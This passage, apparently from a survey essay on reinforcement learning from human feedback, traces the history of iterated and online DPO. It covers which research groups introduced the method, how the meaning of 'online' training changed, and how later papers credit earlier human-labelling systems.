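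OffSeeker also beats some larger agents trained online, such as the 32-billion-parameter WebSailor, which scored 25.5 on BrowseComp-ZH. But a newer 30-billion-parameter WebSailor rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on that benchmark through reinforcement learning, a much larger gain than OffSeeker got from DPO. For the 9-billion-parameter agent DeepDive, reinforcement learning slightly lowered its score, from 15.7 to 15.1. These results show that the benefit of online training varies widely, but they can't show when it is worthwhile, because the agents differ in size, data and training.

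## Who is credited, and how the word "online" shifted

Iterated and online DPO developed in a few papers that appeared between December 2023 and May 2024. Their order is hard to establish because researchers revise preprints, and material added later still carries the original date.

### Who published first

Xiong and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in December 2023 under the title "Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback". Its main text sketched a loop that collects new labels as the policy changes, but did not name or test iterated DPO. The current title and the iterated DPO experiments came in later versions, which cite work from 2024. The controlled comparison of iterated and offline DPO therefore probably dates from 2024, although people cite the paper as 2023.

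Xu and colleagues posted their paper later the same month, judging by the preprint numbers, which run in order of submission. Their first version included a method called "Iterative DPO" and its results on AlpacaFarm, although "iterative" was added to the title only later. On this evidence, Xu's group was the first of the two to name and test iterated DPO, while Xiong's group was the first to present the theory of a loop that collects new labels.

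Yuan and colleagues followed with self-rewarding training in January 2024, and Guo and colleagues with online DPO in February. Snorkel's model also came out early that year. In a later version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues describe the Snorkel model and self-rewarding training as concurrent variants of iterative DPO. They call Snorkel's work complementary to their own because it offers a practical recipe, while theirs is mainly theoretical. They say Yuan and colleagues' method differs mainly in using the policy itself as the judge. They don't mention Xu's group in that passage, and their abstract lists an iterative version of DPO among the paper's "novel" algorithms.

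The two December groups probably arrived at the idea independently. Xu's reference list doesn't include Xiong's paper, and they started from different traditions. Xu and colleagues were extending the Cringe Loss, which Adolphs and colleagues introduced in 2022 for responses labelled simply good or bad. That method already had a repeated version, in which a classifier labelled the model's own responses and the model trained on them. Xu's group adapted the loss to preference pairs, then tried the same second round with DPO, noting that this was "not the prescribed approach in the original paper". With human preference data, a second round improved results for all four losses they tried by 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points, and DPO gained the most.

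Xiong and colleagues instead took their loop from the weekly rounds of human labelling at Anthropic and Meta.

### What each group meant by "online"

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used "online data collection" to mean that people labelled the current policy's responses during a training run. Stiennon and colleagues kept this usage a year later, so they could describe their project as offline even though they trained every policy with PPO.

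Anthropic's researchers called their weekly loop "online" because each round collected human labels on responses from newer policies. But they noted that the word normally implies training one model continuously, whereas they trained new models each round. The usual meaning depends on whether the same model keeps learning, not on who labels its responses.

Xiong and colleagues define offline learning as learning without further human feedback. Their definition includes PPO with a fixed reward model, fine-tuning on the responses that a reward model scores highest, and RSO, which trains DPO on pairs selected by rejection sampling. All three use newly generated responses, but the labels come from a model fitted to earlier human judgments. They compare this to semi-supervised learning, in which a model trained on a small labelled dataset labels further training examples. They say they included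 the discussion partly to "clarify some confusing concepts in RLHF".

Schulman and colleagues had already counted PPO among online methods in 2017. It is still online when applied to language models if the reward model counts as the environment, and Tang and colleagues used the word this way in 2024.

These usages ask for different things to be renewed, so the same procedure can pass one test and fail another:

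| What must be renewed | Ziegler and colleagues' online runs | PPO with a frozen reward model | Anthropic's weekly loop | Iterated DPO with a frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, during a run | Yes | No | Only between runs | No |
| The same policy, by further training | Yes | Yes | No | In some versions |
| Labels from people or an accepted substitute | Yes | Only if the reward model counts as a substitute | Yes | Only if the reward model counts as a substitute |
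| Responses, from the current policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | At the start of each round |

Ziegler and colleagues' online runs pass every test, as does the 2017 system for games and robots. Those early systems were therefore online in a fuller sense than most methods called online today.

### From labels to responses

The change in emphasis probably reflects what researchers were comparing their methods with. In 2019, the alternative to online training was PPO with human labels collected beforehand. By 2024, it was DPO on a stored dataset. PPO with a frozen reward model looks offline compared with a system in which people label responses throughout training, but online compared with DPO on another model's responses. This explanation is inferred from how the papers use the word and is not stated in them.

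*RLHF Workflow*, an open recipe from May 2024, fits the inference. Dong and colleagues write that the open model Zephyr, which used ChatGPT as a teacher, popularised DPO, and that many open-source projects followed its example. They call this training offline and off-policy because other models had usually written the responses before it began. They also divide earlier RLHF methods into two groups, and apply the word "offline" to DPO and its relatives but not to PPO.

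Dong and colleagues' recipe shares four authors with Xiong and colleagues' paper, but the two seem to draw the line between online and offline learning in different places. Dong and colleagues say that online iterative learning means, roughly, deploying intermediate models and asking people for feedback on their responses. In their own training runs, however, the labels come from a reward model trained on public preference datasets collected earlier, not from people. By Xiong and colleagues' definition, this looks like offline learning with labels from a model.

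The recipe counts as online because it defines a "preference oracle" that stands in for a human rater, so each new query to the oracle counts as new feedback. The first version of Xiong's paper had already allowed something similar when it noted that new labels could come from people or from GPT-4.

This reflects a reasonable distinction. A judge trained on many datasets can contain information about preferences that a policy trained on one dataset lacks, and Dong and colleagues separately treat the case where both learn from the same dataset. But in their recipe, the policy had been through only supervised fine-tuning before the first round, so nearly everything it learned about human preferences came through the reward model, as it does in PPO with a frozen reward model. The two procedures differ in how they update the policy and how often they sample from it, but neither collects new human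 judgments.

### How three papers assign credit

Xu's, Xiong's and Dong's groups each comment in their papers on where iterated training came from. Three papers are too few to show how the field as a whole assigns credit, and these are not independent, since two share authors and each group is partly describing its own contributions.

| Paper | Credit for repeated training | Credit for iterated DPO |
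|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Earlier work on the Cringe Loss | Their own extension of DPO |
| Xiong and colleagues, later version | Anthropic and Llama 2 | Their own work, with Snorkel and Yuan and colleagues as concurrent |
| Dong and colleagues | Anthropic and Llama 2 | Xiong's group for the theory; twelve papers for the evidence |

The twelve papers that Dong and colleagues cite for the advantage of online iterative methods include work on self-rewarding training, Nash equilibria and online IPO as well as iterated DPO. They group these methods together, although some sample for every update and others sample once per round. They recommend Guo and colleagues' paper for its extensive experiments with different losses, and credit the Snorkel team with the narrower finding that a very small judge can provide useful labels.

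The early human-labelling systems get less credit than they deserve. Dong and colleagues cite InstructGPT and Llama 2 when they discuss the benefits of online learning with PPO. They cite the 2017 and 2019 papers for establishing RLHF, not for collecting labels during training. InstructGPT is an odd choice because most of its comparisons came from supervised policies and the project did not test what new rounds of labels added.

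Xiong and colleagues go further and cite the 2017 and 2019 papers as examples of PPO with a fixed reward. That is true of Ziegler and colleagues' offline runs in the 2019 paper, but in their online runs they retrained the reward model 19 times. The 2017 system also updated its reward model throughout training. By 2024, researchers seem to have thought of a frozen reward model as standard in RLHF, and to have assumed that earlier systems had one too.

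### Rediscovery or something new

Iterated DPO is the batched scheme that Ziegler and colleagues proposed in 2019, with DPO replacing reward modelling and PPO, so DPO's successors arguably rediscovered what RLHF researchers already knew.

But two of the three later groups plainly knew about the earlier practice, so "rediscovery" is misleading. Xiong and colleagues say that Llama 2 motivated their theoretical setting, in which training starts with an existing dataset and adds new batches to it. For Llama 2, Meta started with about 1.5 million public comparisons, kept them in the training data throughout, and collected about 1.4 million more.

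Their theory also gave a reason for what developers were already doing. They recommend comparing the best current policy with a second one, chosen to make the comparison informative. Anthropic deployed policies from different points in training, Meta varied the sampling temperature, and Snorkel chose the best and worst of four responses. These methods are at most loose approximations of the recommended approach, because none of them measures uncertainty, which the theory requires.

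The rediscovery reading fits Xu's group a little better, since they came to repeated training through the Cringe Loss. But they cited InstructGPT and Llama 2 as models trained by RLHF, and described RLHF as using a reward model to label the policy's samples during training. They presented iterated DPO as a variant worth comparing with their own method, not as a major discovery.

Dong and colleagues claimed to make iterated training accessible to open-source projects. They wrote that open-source RLHF projects were "still largely confined to the offline learning setting" and aimed to "fill in this gap" with a recipe that others could easily reproduce. Anthropic and Meta had shown that repeated rounds worked, but outsiders could not get all the data, models and training details. PPO was a further obstacle because it needs more memory and tuning than most open-source groups can manage. Releasing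 a complete recipe based on DPO addressed both problems, which is probably the strongest reason to call the later work a new contribution.

The theory was also new, although its practical value is less certain. Xiong and colleagues claim, among other things, that the number of comparisons needed depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how complicated the language model is. If people mostly want polite answers, for instance, a fairly small number of comparisons could be enough to learn that preference, even for a very large policy. They suggest that the Snorkel model's success with a small judge may partly confirm this. This evidence is weak because a small judge can still need many comparisons to train, and Snorkel's result doesn't measure how many.

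Both papers also anticipated a later explanation for the online advantage. Xiong and colleagues suggested that a reward model may generalise better than a policy from the same number of comparisons, and Dong and colleagues made much the same conjecture. Swamy and colleagues and then Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested versions of this idea in 2025 and 2026. The later teams deserve credit for the evidence, but the idea was already circulating when iterated DPO was new.

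Automated labelling was the least original part. Reward models had been scoring new responses in PPO since 2019, and both SLiC-HF and RSO used a ranking model to label sampled pairs in 2023. Dong and colleagues used a model because of cost. Xu and colleagues don't give cost as a reason, and may have used a model for convenience, since AlpacaFarm already supplied a reward model and 20,000 prompts without responses.

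The substitution also lost much of what Anthropic wanted from its weekly loop. Iterated DPO with a frozen reward model still uses new samples, but people no longer correct the reward model. Meta's six rounds for Llama 3 combined DPO with new human comparisons, so they followed Anthropic's loop more closely than most methods published as online or iterative DPO.
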